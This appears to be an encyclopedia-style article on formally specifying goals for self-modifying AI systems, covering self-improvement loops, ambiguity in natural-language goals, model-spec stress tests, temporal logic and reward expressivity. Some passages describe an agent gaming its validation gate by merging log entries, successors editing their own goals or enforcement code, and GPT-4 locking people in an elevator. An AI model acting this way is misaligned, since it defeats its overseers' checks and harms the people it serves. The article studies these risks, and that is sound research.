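# Formal specification of goals for self-modifying AI systems

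## What it means to give a goal to a system that rewrites itself

A self-modifying AI system can rewrite its own code, parameters, memory or goals, or build the system that replaces it. The version that acts on a goal may therefore not be the version that received it, a problem that ordinary machines do not pose. One response is formal specification, which means writing the goal in a language with a fixed grammar and a mathematically defined meaning, so that a machine can check whether a given version of the system meets it. Software engineers have long used this method on programs that do not modify themselves. Applying it to self-modifying programs also requires logic, decision theory and, more recently, experiments on agents built around large language models.

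The idea of self-improving machines is much older than any machine that could improve itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) begins its history of the subject with the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early program that did rewrite part of itself, held its problem-solving rules as data that it could generate, modify and test. Jürgen Schmidhuber criticized it in 1987 for depending on its user to interpret the output and prune the unproductive rules, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, repeats the criticism. EURISKO's user knew the goal and could apply it directly, but a system that runs without such a user needs the goal written down.

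### The basic terms

A household might hand its grocery orders to a software agent with the instruction "Don't let us run out of milk, and don't waste any." That instruction is a goal specification, which is a statement in any language of what a system is meant to achieve or avoid. A formal specification of the same goal might require that stock(*d*) > 0 on every day *d*, and that the household throw away at most half a litre of milk in any week. A program can check both conditions against a log of the fridge.

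The conditions are not entirely faithful, meaning that they do not fully match what the household intended. They are too strict in August, when the family is away, because they forbid letting the stock of milk run down. They are also too loose, because a spoonful at the bottom of the carton satisfies the first condition.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action based on what has happened so far, such as "if less than half a litre is left and no order is open, order one litre". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers being better. Suppose it subtracts 10 for each day without milk and 1 for each litre poured away. A week with one dry day scores −10 and a week with two wasted litres scores −2, so an agent that maximises this function will over-order. The household may dislike that trade-off, but the function at least specifies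 one, which the original sentence did not. An agent need not contain a utility function. One built on a language model may have only the sentence in its instructions and whatever inclinations it acquired in training.

Suppose the agent orders too late before public holidays and rewrites its ordering rule to fix the problem. The change is a self-modification, and the version that runs afterwards is the successor. Building a new agent and handing over the job would also count as self-modification.

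### What such a system can change

Ren and colleagues describe an agent at time *t* as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's trained parameters and Σ is the scaffold around the model. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that routes and schedules the work. The policy depends on both θ and Σ, so a change to either can change what the agent does. The pair includes notes the agent saves for future use, but not information it holds only during one task, since that normally disappears when the task ends.

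Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, add a component that matters a great deal here, the improver, which is the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They write one round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where X is the thing under modification, Φ the feedback and I the improver. The improver has a version number of its own, because X may be the improver.

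| What changes | In the grocery agent | Do present systems change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, memory and tools | A stored note to order early before holidays | Yes, routinely |
| Code | The ordering routine | Yes |
| Parameters | Retraining the model on last year's orders | Yes, usually through a training procedure that people wrote |
| The goal | "Waste" comes to mean "more than a litre of waste" | People normally set it, but its text may sit among prompts the agent can edit |
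| The test that judges changes | The way the fridge log counts discarded milk | Some research systems do; others keep it fixed |

The last two rows need explanation. The scheme of Ren and colleagues has no separate component for the goal. A goal given in words belongs with the prompts, and the survey lists safety constraints under control logic. Both are in Σ, the part that an agent can edit directly. Whether a system can alter its goal therefore depends mostly on which files it has permission to write to, and a designer who has not considered this may have granted that permission by default. A change to θ is harder to see because it can alter how the model interprets the goal without changing the wording, which leaves no edited line to read.

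Self-modifying systems differ in whether they can change the test that judges their updates, as two training methods show. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Those answers come from outside the model, so it cannot change the standard. Self-Rewarding Language Models instead use the model's own judgements to improve both the policy and the reward model, which does the scoring. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes both methods and borrows two terms for the difference from an earlier taxonomy. Improvement is bounded when fixed external criteria judge each update, and open-ended when the system can also modify the mechanisms that govern improvement. An agent can rewrite much of itself and still be bounded. Liu and colleagues note that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits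 its own code, can keep fixed rules for accepting a change.

### One cycle, from goal to successor

The cycle begins when a person states a goal, and some of the meaning is lost at this step, before any machine is involved. The household knows that it goes away in August but does not say so. This is underspecification, where the author leaves out a condition they took for granted. The goal is also ambiguous, because "milk" may or may not include the oat milk that one of the children drinks, and the two readings call for different behaviour.

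The system then settles on one reading of the statement, often without telling anyone, and turns it into something it can measure. For example, "wasted" becomes "entered in the log as discarded". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its model Claude, reports that Claude can take an underspecified engineering problem and work out a solution, so people supply the goal but no longer the method. This is useful, but it also means that the system fills more of the gaps and its user sees fewer of them.

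Next the system proposes a change to itself to improve its score on the measure. For example, the grocery agent might find that it can halve the number of discards in the log by merging entries made on the same day, even though this saves no milk. Liu and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to reliable self-improvement, because the process can move steadily in the wrong direction when the evaluation criteria differ from the actual objective.

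A validation gate is a rule that lets a proposed self-modification take effect only if it passes stated tests, such as a rerun of past weeks, a mathematical proof or a person's approval. A gate that counts log entries will pass the merged log with a better score than before. Using a second AI model as the evaluator may do no better. *CARE* warns that biases shared by the generator and the evaluator can reinforce existing errors. Conitzer compares human approval to a bail decision in which the judge sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple tool in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to push back when a superhuman system recommends its successor.

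Finally, the successor interprets the goal for itself. The wording is the same, but the successor may have learned what "discarded" means from a year of merged entries, or it may track servings where its predecessor tracked cartons. The next round starts from the successor's interpretation, so a small error could grow. Researchers at Anthropic consider it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models will compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". They also consider it possible that the models will be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop. They say this is among the things they are least certain about, and no experiment has yet run the loop far enough to settle it.

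### Where this departs from ordinary programming

A programmer might specify a sorting routine by writing that it must return the same items in ascending order. A compiler or proof checker interprets this specification and checks the routine against it. If *s* is the specification and *R* is the program that interprets it, then the specification's meaning is *R*(*s*), which stays the same over time because the routine cannot modify *R*.

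A self-modifying system can change how it interprets its specification, *s*. Version *k* acts on its reading, *R*ₖ(*s*), and its successor acts on *R*ₖ₊₁(*s*). These readings can differ even if *s* is copied perfectly. If the system can also edit the code that enforces the specification, its next version may accept a change that the present one would reject, and the original rule would then no longer offer any protection.

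Compilers change too, and some compile themselves, but people decide on those changes, and a published language standard outside the compiler fixes what a program ought to mean. Designers of an AI system can copy this arrangement by putting the reader and the gate where the system cannot reach them, which solves part of the problem. A formal language helps because its definition fixes much of *R* in advance, but it does not fix which litres in which fridge the word "stock" refers to. Not all designs include this restriction, either. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, but it can rewrite even its theorem prover.

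### How far AI systems now build their successors

These questions are becoming practical because AI does a growing share of AI development at the leading companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. By August, Claude was leading 26% of it, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the February figure was below 1% and that Claude worked fully autonomously on none of the measured work. According to the same article, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of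 task gets done, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. Claude models were therefore assessing Claude's own role, which is a reason to trust the steep trend more than the exact percentage.

OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. 机器之心 reports in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026) that OpenAI's research department ran about 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, whereas before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and states the company's goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028.

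Outside evidence on the effect is more limited. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside, found that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning.

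None of this is yet full recursive self-improvement, although the term's meaning varies. Fortune reports that some companies apply it to any feedback from AI into model development, which has gone on for years. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June, "We are not there yet". *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) instead requires that the improvement procedure update itself, that later rounds inherit the updates, and that each new procedure produce a better system than the old one did from the same starting point and on the same budget. A model that built a stronger successor by the old method with more computing power would fail this test but might still meet Anthropic's definition.

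Autonomy matters more than speed to someone writing a goal, because it determines who interprets the goal and who approves changes to the system. People still do much of both. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People already have a smaller role in approving changes than in setting goals. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, human review had become a bottleneck,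 and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge.

A person who has to write a goal under these conditions needs answers to the following questions, more or less in this order:

1. Which readings of the goal call for different behaviour, and what did its author leave out?
2. In what language should the goal be written, given what that language can express and what a machine can check in it?
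3. Does the formal version mean what the author meant, or is it too loose or too strict?
4. What do the goal's terms refer to once the system describes the world in other terms, servings where there used to be cartons?
5. Which shared vocabulary or written statement can carry the goal from one version, or one builder, to the next?
6. How can an agent hold on to its goal and still let people correct it or switch it off?
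7. Can the present version prove that its successor will keep the goal?
8. If no proof is available, which test results are good enough to admit a change?
9. What can still go wrong when all of this has been done well?

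## How ambiguous goals are misread, and how to find the ambiguity first

People mostly give AI systems their goals in ordinary language, which rarely settles every case. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The language model GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by the laws. After it heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked the couple in to keep them safe. When it later learned that some time had passed, it applied the same laws and let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer risked more harm than good.

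### Four sources of misreading

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways a word can be unclear. It can have several senses, as "harmful" does, so that a reader has to choose between physical, emotional, reputational and other kinds of harm. It can also have a single sense with no agreed boundary, as "tall" does. Some words have both problems, since a reader who takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm still faces borderline cases. Readers can also misread a goal in which every word is clear, because its author left out a condition or because two of its principles conflict.

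The grocery agent, with its instruction "Don't let us run out of milk, and don't waste any", can run into all four.

| Source | Example | How it could harden in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| A word with several senses | "Milk" may or may not include oat milk | The agent records only dairy litres, so its successor has no data on oat milk |
| A vague term | The last spoonful in a carton may or may not count as waste | The agent sets a cut-off of 50 ml, and the successor treats it as the definition |
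| A missing condition | Nobody mentioned that the family is away in August | The agent trains its successor on a history of weekly orders that includes August |
| Conflicting principles | Before a long weekend, avoiding a shortage means risking waste | The agent weights shortage over waste at ten to one and builds that ratio into the successor's utility function |

The last column is hypothetical. The general argument for it comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who call the process interpretive lock-in. Once one reading circulates through documents and tools, routines come to depend on it and reopening the question becomes harder. Their examples come from other fields. A translator's model may render a deliberately ambiguous phrase in one way, and later editions copy it. Social scientists may use a model to label posts as "toxic", and later analyses then treat its labels as the truth.

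Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave different language models the same written principles and asked which of two responses each principle favoured. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they picked the same response 73% of the time. A single model was consistent with itself about 81% of the time, so much of the inconsistency exists before anyone changes the model, and switching models adds perhaps eight points. *What Prompts Don't Say: Understanding and Managing Underspecification in LLM Prompts* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. It found that models often guessed a requirement that the prompt omitted, but they did so inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to degrade when the model was updated.

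An existing training method can also put a reading into a successor's parameters. When developers train a new model on a written constitution, a judge model evaluates responses against the principles. Its judgements become training data, so the new model learns whatever reading the judge applied. However, none of these studies follows one ambiguous term through several rounds of self-modification, and how fast a reading becomes fixed is unknown.

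### Models that settle the question without asking

A system that noticed an ambiguity could ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one valid interpretation. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When ten models were asked to say whether each question was ambiguous, most of them correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on about 5% of ambiguous questions. When given relevant background passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less.

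The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous. The models are also old (the newest is GPT-4.1), and current ones may ask more. But Su and Cardie's explanation, that models learn to answer directly if raters reward direct answers, would apply to any model that learns from human ratings.

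Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a term's several legitimate readings and the people who would normally argue over the term never get the chance. In 2023 a law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depict "sex acts", and the district used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case under that law, and a yes-or-no answer hides this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful, but they object to choices that nobody can see or contest.

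A model can also fail to request clarification because it has learned only one reading. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model that has learned about only one film has no alternative to offer. They estimate which readings a model has learned by having it list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions afresh. They count an answer if the model reliably returns to it. Larger models had learned more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. A goal whose wording stays the same can therefore look clear to the present version of a system and ambiguous to a better-informed successor.

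### Stress-testing a published specification

Even if models will not point out ambiguities unprompted, their disagreements may reveal them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a taxonomy of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, plus two slanted versions in which the user already leans one way. One request asks for a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Discarding failed attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them distinct enough to draw different behaviour.

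Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded. Claude 4 Opus then scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request *x* is

D(x) = max over the two values *v* of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ),

where rᵢᵛ is the score of model *i* on value *v* and SD is the standard deviation. More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

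Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models points to defects in the specification. They had three models check the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. They focused on scenarios where the checkers found all five responses non-compliant or doubtful, because if five quite different responses all fail, there may be no response that would pass. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement to 9.7% in the highest.

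This inference is not airtight. The five models come from one company and could share a flaw that has nothing to do with the text. The checkers also agreed with one another only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. What makes the result more convincing is that the researchers read through examples and found identifiable defects:

- The Model Spec tells models to assume that users mean well and also to withhold dangerous information. Some requests have both a research use and a harmful one, so helping breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other.
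- It asks for an "objective point of view". On whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and each had a defensible idea of objectivity.
- It lacks the detail to rank acceptable responses. All the models declined to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some of them went on to suggest lawful ways to stay safe. The checkers passed them all.

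Disagreements between the checkers were also informative. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that omitting established theories made it inaccurate.

Models can agree with each other even when a text is unclear or they are not following it. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, however, models should present views from any part of the spectrum, and a similar example about a tobacco company has the model comply. A search for disagreement alone would miss this case.

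### What happens when models apply one rule at a time

He and colleagues paraphrased 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and had five open-weight models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges failed to reach consensus in more than half of the scenarios, and for two of those, in more than 85%. One of those two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to, say, a request for help with a spreadsheet. A single dissenter was enough to break the consensus, so these percentages do not mean that the judges were evenly split.

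For finer comparisons the researchers used entropy. If P(y) is the share of readers who reach verdict *y* on scenario *s*, then

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

With yes-or-no verdicts this is 0 when everyone agrees, about 0.72 when one reader in five dissents, and 1 when the readers split evenly.

They then tried telling the judges how to read the rules. Courts traditionally read a rule either narrowly, keeping to its text, or broadly, serving its purpose. Without instructions, all five models tended on average to give the broad reading's verdict in scenarios where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, though most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. The researchers tested these two instructions and ten more specific ones from legal practice on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the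 judges had no instruction, but how much an instruction reduced it depended on the rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule on humanity's benefit.

Redrafting the rules had a larger effect. One judge model applied each rule under all twelve instructions to simulate twelve readers, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to make their verdicts agree. For the five rules that He and colleagues tried, average entropy on new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

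One of the redrafts shows that a new rule can be much clearer than the original and also too loose. The original rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says that it must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. An account of the slave trade that neither condemns nor defends it satisfies the new rule but would arguably break the original. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and for the redrafts the researchers selected, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. The paper's discussion mentions a shift in this rule, although it describes the two versions in reverse order. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

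### Measuring ambiguity by its consequences

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to laws, contracts and policies. Its measure, DELTA, defines ambiguity as disagreement among a chosen set of readers about what a text allows in a chosen set of cases. For each case, every reader answers whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. The second question is needed because the answer to one does not always determine the answer to the other. For example, a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework does not prohibit a student from quizzing herself with AI, but a reader may hesitate to say that the rule permits this.

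The two answers combine into a judgement of 1 for clear permission, 0 for clear prohibition and ½ when the reader says neither. If x̄ⱼ is the average judgement on case *j* and there are *m* cases, the score is

DELTA = (1/m) Σⱼ 4x̄ⱼ(1 − x̄ⱼ).

Suppose nine of ten readers say the household's instruction permits freezing surplus milk and one says it prohibits this. That case adds 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 to the score. An even split adds 1, as does a case on which every reader is undecided, so the score rises both when readers disagree and when nobody can tell whether the text applies.

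In the automated version of the method, language models invent the cases and interpret the policies in place of human readers. Dong and colleagues compared its scores with those from a panel of American adults, who applied 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. The rank correlation was 0.48, which is moderate, and it comes from a single subject area. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was did much worse. The researchers also built a set of policies in which some sound decisive but divide readers, while others sound vague but are read consistently. Direct ratings put these almost exactly in the wrong order, but the set was designed to defeat direct ratings, so it shows only that the failure is possible. Even so, it is better to have a model decide cases than to rely on its opinion of whether a sentence is clear. DELTA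 scores are relative, so they can be used to compare two drafts on the same cases and readers but not to certify that one draft is unambiguous.

### Why a system cannot always check its own reading

A self-modifying system might try to find ambiguities itself by checking, before each change, that it has understood its rules. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves that even a simple version of that check is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. No known fast method solves every instance of such a problem, and most theorists believe none exists.

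In the simple version of the problem, each ambiguous term has two senses, and constraints limit which senses can go together. The task is to decide whether any choice of senses satisfies all the constraints. In Young's example, a system must be helpful (do what users request, or serve their best interests), be honest (state no falsehoods, or actively correct misconceptions) and protect privacy (share no data externally, or record no conversations). Doing what users request requires a record of the conversation, so it rules out the stricter sense of privacy. Correcting misconceptions may go against a request, so it requires the "best interests" sense of helpful.

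The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as (x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The translation goes as follows:

1. For each variable xᵢ, create an ambiguous term tᵢ with one sense that stands for "true" and one that stands for "false".
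2. For each clause, create a constraint. The clause above becomes: t₁ has its "true" sense, or t₂ has its "false" sense, or t₃ has its "true" sense.
3. Add a statement which claims that some reading of these terms satisfies every constraint.

The statement is true exactly when the formula has a solution. The translation takes time proportional to the formula's length, so it is not the source of the difficulty. A computer can check a proposed reading in one pass through the constraints, so the task is in NP.

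This is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as theorists believe, any fast method will fail on some rule sets, but the result does not show that a typical rule set is hard. Young's example has only eight combinations, and a set with twenty terms has about a million, which a computer can check in moments. Young suggests that a system which responds quickly under complex rules cannot have checked them completely, but that follows only if the rules form a large and hard instance. He answers the average-case objection by arguing that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for it. This is persuasive where an attacker can add terms or constraints, but less so where the rules are fixed in advance and someone has already checked them.

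A system also cannot use the check to determine whether it has the right reading. In the example, five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and they include both senses of "helpful", so knowing that a consistent reading exists reveals very little about what the author meant. Young conjectures that confirming there is only one reading is harder still, and proposes that a system that finds two valid readings of a safety-critical term should stop and ask a person. The proof also assumes that somebody has already listed the senses and constraints, which is most of the work for real documents. Young recommends that authors write separate rules that share few terms, so that choosing a sense in one rule does not restrict the choices in the others.

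### The case for leaving some terms open

Lawmakers often leave terms open deliberately. An open term can cover technology the drafters never imagined, and it lets judges apply a general principle to unusual facts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that a constitution that favours judgement over rules is, in principle, more robust to new circumstances. A self-modifying system will probably meet more new circumstances than most other systems.

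Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement as noise. They argue that the models disagree about humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios because reasonable people disagree about it too. Anyone who redrafts the wording to remove the disagreement is making a moral choice that looks like a technical fix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be even more worried if the models all agreed, since that would suggest a consensus that does not exist.

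He et al. grant that openness has value but say this value depends on the surrounding institutions. Courts publish reasons, follow precedent and hear appeals, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. AI training has nothing comparable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a partial substitute, in which people decide a varied set of example cases and attach the decisions to the principles.

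Dong and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that vagueness helps people who disagree accept the same text. In four online public consultations, they found no consistent sign that more ambiguous proposals won support from both sides. In a separate experiment, where groups with opposing views rated statements written by an AI mediator, the more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and won over hardly any opponents. These findings are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers.

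The disagreement depends mostly on who will settle the open term later. A court does this in law, but in a self-modifying system the successor does it unless the designer arranges otherwise. The household can safely leave "waste" open if the agent asks them about doubtful cases, but this is much less safe if the agent decides those cases itself and trains its replacement on the results.

### A procedure for finding ambiguity

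*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a procedure used at Cisco, which needs precise definitions of harmful content for automated moderation. Models from different vendors label the same conversations. An AI tool traces each disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction, a person accepts or changes it, and the models label the conversations again. For harassment, the Cisco team merged a two-paragraph public description, a labelling workbook and a classification prompt into one definition of more than 300 lines. On conversations not used for drafting, models with paragraph-length definitions disagreed on 2 to 66 per 1,000. With the long definitions, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, an improvement of up to 57 times.

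Other results are less impressive. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that applied a whole list of principles with a simple majority vote of the same principles. Rewriting the principles raised agreement between the two only from 73% to 78%. Length also causes problems. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the stronger ones, and *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse.

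Someone writing a goal could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before anyone else reads the goal, write down your own verdicts on twenty or thirty cases. They are a record of what you meant that does not depend on the wording.
2. Have a model invent harder cases. Ask for some that satisfy one draft and violate another, and for some that set two of the goal's principles against each other. Include ordinary cases too.
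3. Give the goal and the cases to several readers who cannot see one another's answers. Use models from different vendors, because models from one family share biases, and include people whom the goal affects. Ask whether the goal permits each case and whether it prohibits it.
4. Find the cause of each split. If a word has several senses, choose one. If a term is vague, set a boundary or give examples. Add any missing condition, and where principles conflict, say which one wins or how to trade them off. Formalising the text twice, independently, can expose ambiguities that the cases missed.
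5. Let a person approve each change and add the disputed case to the text as an example. If the term should stay open, name who will decide it.
6. Test the new draft on the old cases and on fresh ones, then compare the readers' verdicts with your own from the first step. If the readers all agree with one another and disagree with you, the text is now clear and wrong.
7. Run the test again with each successor as one of the readers, before it takes over, even if nobody has touched the wording.

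## Choosing the language in which the goal is written

Once readers agree on what a goal means, its author still has to write it in a language that a machine can check. People on AI-safety forums have long argued about how high-level that language should be. A low-level language of numbers and program variables is exact, and can express a limit on how far a person may walk on every seventh day in one line of code. The commandment to love one's neighbour has no obvious encoding, yet people have understood it in much the same way for two thousand years. Scholars of the stricter rules, meanwhile, still have to decide whether starting a washing machine counts as work. The usual objection to high-level goals is that an optimiser will exploit any room for interpretation, though even some programming languages do not define how certain expressions behave. Others proposed Lojban, a constructed language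 with an unambiguous grammar, or expected the system to infer its goal from human decisions, with nothing written down.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating grammar and vocabulary as one choice. A formula can have an exact grammar and still contain a word as abstract as "permitted". Something outside the formula then has to determine when the word applies, usually a labelling function that takes a situation and returns the words that are true of it. Formalising a goal leaves its abstract concepts in place but reduces them to a short list of words that still need definitions.

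Five kinds of language are the main candidates.

| Language | What it can express | What a machine can check | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function over histories: a number for each whole sequence of observations and actions | Any consistent trade-off, including one that depends on the distant past | The score of a recorded history | It is the most general way to state trade-offs |
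| Markov reward: a number for each state and action, which the agent adds up over time | Goals whose value builds up step by step | The reward at each step and, in a small known environment, whether any reward fits the goal | Standard learning algorithms use it, some with guarantees |
| Temporal logic: formulas about the order of events | "Always", "eventually" and "until", but no trade-offs | Whether a finite model of the system satisfies the formula | It is close to the way people phrase rules |
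| Reward machine: a finite automaton that issues rewards as events occur | Rewards that depend on a limited summary of the past | Every state and transition of the automaton | It adds memory and still works with standard learning algorithms |
| Program contract: conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs | Properties of the code and its data | A proof that the code meets the contract on every input | The same contract can apply to every rewrite of the code |

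### "Act only with permission" as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a way to specify how programs should behave over time. A run of the system is an infinite sequence of steps, and each basic proposition is true or false at each step. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) define Gφ to mean that φ is true at every step from now on, and Fφ to mean that φ is true now or at some later step. Xφ means that φ is true at the next step, and ψUφ means that φ eventually becomes true and ψ stays true until it does.

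Suppose the grocery agent may place an order only when the household has approved it. The permission rule is

G(act → permitted).

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the agent can break this rule only by ordering without permission. If the agent never orders anything, "act" is false at every step, which makes the implication true at every step. The whole formula therefore holds, and the agent fully meets its specification even though the household has no milk.

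The specification is too loose because its author took for granted that the agent would do its job. A response rule supplies the missing condition:

G((request ∧ permitted) → F act).

At every step, if there is a request and permission for it, the agent must act then or later. If a permitted request arrives on day 5 and the agent does not act then or later, "F act" is false on day 5, so the formula fails.

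The two rules still leave gaps. The response rule has no deadline, so no finite log can prove that the agent broke it. Replacing "F act" with "act ∨ X act ∨ XX act" gives the agent two further steps, and a finite log can then show that an order was late. A single order also satisfies the response rule for every earlier request, because it makes "F act" true on all the days before it. The rules can also conflict. If the household withdraws permission on day 6 and never restores it, an agent that needed a day to prepare the order must break one of them. Replacing "F act" with "F(act ∨ ¬permitted)" removes the conflict, but then the agent can wait for permission to lapse. None of these versions helps if the agent can edit the file that records permission.

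### What a reward for each step cannot express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The standard reward is Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on what came before. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals such a reward can express in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One type of goal they considered is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if all of them are optimal and every other policy scores lower.

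Some simple goals fail this test. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, whatever it does, and can go left or right in each. The goal is to do the same thing in both states, and either direction will do. The household might similarly want all its orders to come from one shop without caring which. Let f(a) be the total discounted reward from choosing action *a* whenever the agent is in state 1, and g(a) the same for state 2. The four policies have these values:

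- always left: f(L) + g(L)
- always right: f(R) + g(R)
- left, then right: f(L) + g(R)
- right, then left: f(R) + g(L)

The values of always-left and always-right add up to the same total as the values of the two mixed policies. If always-left and always-right both have the highest possible value, M, the values of the mixed policies must total 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

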